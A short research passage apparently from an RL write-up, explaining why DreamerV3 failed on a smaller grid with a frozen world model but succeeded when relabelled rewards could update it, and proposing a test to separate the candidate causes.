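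On the smaller grid, DreamerV3 failed with a frozen world model but succeeded when the relabelled rewards could also change the model. The recordings and the reward were the same in both cases, so the obstacle in this environment was in the model itself, such as a latent state that did not represent the new goal in a usable form. Reward gradients from the old task may have caused this, or the decoder may have given too little weight to the agent's position. Training the same model without the old reward gradients would distinguish these explanations.
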